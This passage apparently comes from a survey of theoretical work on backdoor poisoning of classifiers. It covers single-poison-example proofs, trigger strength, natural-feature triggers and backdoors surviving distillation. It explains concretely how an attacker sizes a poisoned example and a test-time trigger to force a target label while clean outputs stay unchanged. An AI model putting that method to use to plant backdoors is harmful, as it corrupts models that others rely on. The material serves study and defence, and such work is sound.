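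Those experiments used training points drawn from Gaussian distributions, with only the means and covariances taken from the image datasets. On MNIST, with 1% of one class poisoned, attack success was 97% with the quadratic unit and 15% without it. However, clean accuracy also differed, at 97% with the unit and 85% without it, and the theory predicts no difference. Better evidence comes from training the same neural network with and without feature learning. On all four datasets, a weaker trigger was enough at every poison fraction when the network could learn features.

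Seddik and Seddik present their result as a possible explanation for Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant, but it explains only part of that finding. For a trigger of fixed strength, their formula still requires a fixed *fraction* of poison, so the number of poisoned examples has to grow with the dataset. Keeping the number constant while the dataset grows 100-fold would require a trigger 3.2 times as strong.

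### One poisoned example

Wang and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could succeed as the poison fraction shrinks towards zero. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that a single poisoned example can be enough if the attacker is allowed to make it very large.

The attacker doesn't need to see any of the clean data. For a linear classifier, the theorem assumes the attacker knows the learning algorithm, the number of training examples $n$, a limit $R$ on the length of clean inputs and a limit $B$ on the size of the model's scores. The attacker also knows the constant $c$ in the training objective, which minimises $\frac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ plus $c$ times the sum of the hinge losses. An example's hinge loss is zero when its score is on the correct side of the boundary by at least 1.

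The poisoned example $x_p$ has length $r$ and points in a random direction. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given input. Let $\gamma$ be a number such that, with high probability, the cosine of the angle between $x_p$ and every training input is less than $\gamma$.

Now suppose that the trained model's score on $x_p$ were less than 1. The poisoned example would then add $c\,x_p$ to the weights, which contributes $cr^2$ to its own score. The $n$ clean examples together could lower that score by at most $cn\gamma Rr$. The score would therefore be at least $cr^2 - cn\gamma Rr$, which exceeds 1 if

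$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\gamma R + \sqrt{n^2\gamma^2R^2 + \frac{4}{c}}\right)$$

This contradicts the assumption, so the score on $x_p$ must be at least 1. At test time, the attacker adds $B x_p$ to an input, which raises its score by at least $B$. No clean score is below $-B$, so the classifier always gives the target label.

For 50,000 inputs with 3,072 values each, $\gamma$ is about 0.09, so the poisoned example would have to be about 4,400 times as long as the longest allowed clean input. Much shorter poisoned examples worked in experiments on seven datasets. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image, although the trigger added at test time was about four times that length. Attack success was 100% on the classification tasks, and clean performance fell modestly in some cases. Peinemann and colleagues say they don't study whether anyone would notice the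 poisoned example.

If the attacker knows a direction in which clean data have no component, $\gamma$ is zero and $r > 1/\sqrt{c}$ is enough. For linear models, the researchers also prove that the backdoored and clean models then give identical outputs on every clean input, which is the strictest kind of consistency, without a penalty on the outputs. The proof splits the weights into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it. Clean examples affect only the second part and the poisoned example affects only the first, so training fits the two separately. When the researchers added an always-zero feature to their datasets and used it for the trigger, the two models' predictions on 100 test inputs matched to two decimal places.

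The guarantee is weaker when the clean data do vary in the trigger's direction. The risk on clean data is then at most $1/(1 - 1/n)$ times the risk on the poisoned mixture, so the model does well on clean inputs if it has learned the mixture well. The guarantee also assumes that the training set consists of $n$ random draws from that mixture, and about 37% of such sets would contain no poisoned example.

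The theorem for neural networks also assumes that the network is very wide, has no constant terms and stays close to its random initial weights, and that the attacker knows a limit on how quickly its output changes around the poisoned example. Without constant terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so a large enough trigger can outweigh any image's effect on the output.

### What the models leave out

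Flynn et al. and Seddik and Seddik draw their poisoned examples at random from the same class that they later test. Their models therefore can't capture entanglement, or the losses that Li et al. saw when they poisoned only some classes. The models also always include clean examples from that class, so they can't show what happens without a contrast between clean and poisoned examples. They mostly describe the fully trained model, which leaves out the effects of batch size and data order.

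All four theories treat a trigger as a vector added to the input. This suits a pattern blended into a photograph better than a word in a sentence, whose effect depends on the words around it. They also measure the trigger by the length of this vector, which is a poor guide to how visible the trigger is. On a CIFAR-10 image, a trigger of length 0.5 could change each of the 12 colour values in a 2 × 2 patch by 37 brightness levels out of 255, or each of the image's 3,072 values by about 2.

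In these models, the trigger is also usually unrelated to the classes. When Seddik and Seddik drop this assumption, a trigger that points towards the target class can change even a clean classifier's prediction. They don't count this as a backdoor, because it requires no poisoned training data.

### Triggers that clean data already contain

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the distinction is largely artificial. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that adding antlers made CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer". Nobody had tampered with the training data in either case. Khaddaj and colleagues also pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs, producing unusual but plausible training images whose labels were still correct. Adding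 hats to other images then made the classifier more likely to predict "cat".

They conclude that a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. They argue from these examples rather than from a formal impossibility proof. Their argument doesn't rule out detection by a defender who knows, for instance, that a certain pixel is always dark.

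Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the training data. They measure strength by how much the model's output on examples with a feature changes when the training set contains one more such example. If $g(k)$ is the average output after training on $k$ examples with the feature, its strength is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

The assumption is tied to a backdoor's usefulness. If some natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, that feature would itself make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

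If the trigger is a common natural pattern, some clean inputs already contain it, so the backdoor changes the model's answers to them. A trigger along a direction the clean data doesn't use avoids this problem. But clean inputs that contain the trigger can help the backdoor survive when someone trains a new model on the old one's outputs.

In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained ImageNet classifiers as teachers, using either artificial triggers or patterns that occur naturally in many images, then distilled each teacher into a student using only clean images. All the teachers had attack success rates above 96%. In the students, the artificial triggers worked at most 1% of the time, while the natural patterns worked 95% to 99% of the time. The natural patterns also lowered the teachers' clean accuracy more, by 1.6 to 3.6 percentage points, compared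 with 0.3 to 1.6 for the artificial triggers.

Lee and colleagues explain that a student trained on clean images gets no examples of its teacher's response to an artificial trigger, but often gets examples of the teacher's response to a natural pattern. This explanation is incomplete, because Wang and Zhao's *BackWeak* backdoors did pass to students through clean inputs. The natural-pattern backdoors survived distillation on a different collection of photographs, but attack success in the students fell to zero when the distillation data left out the target class.
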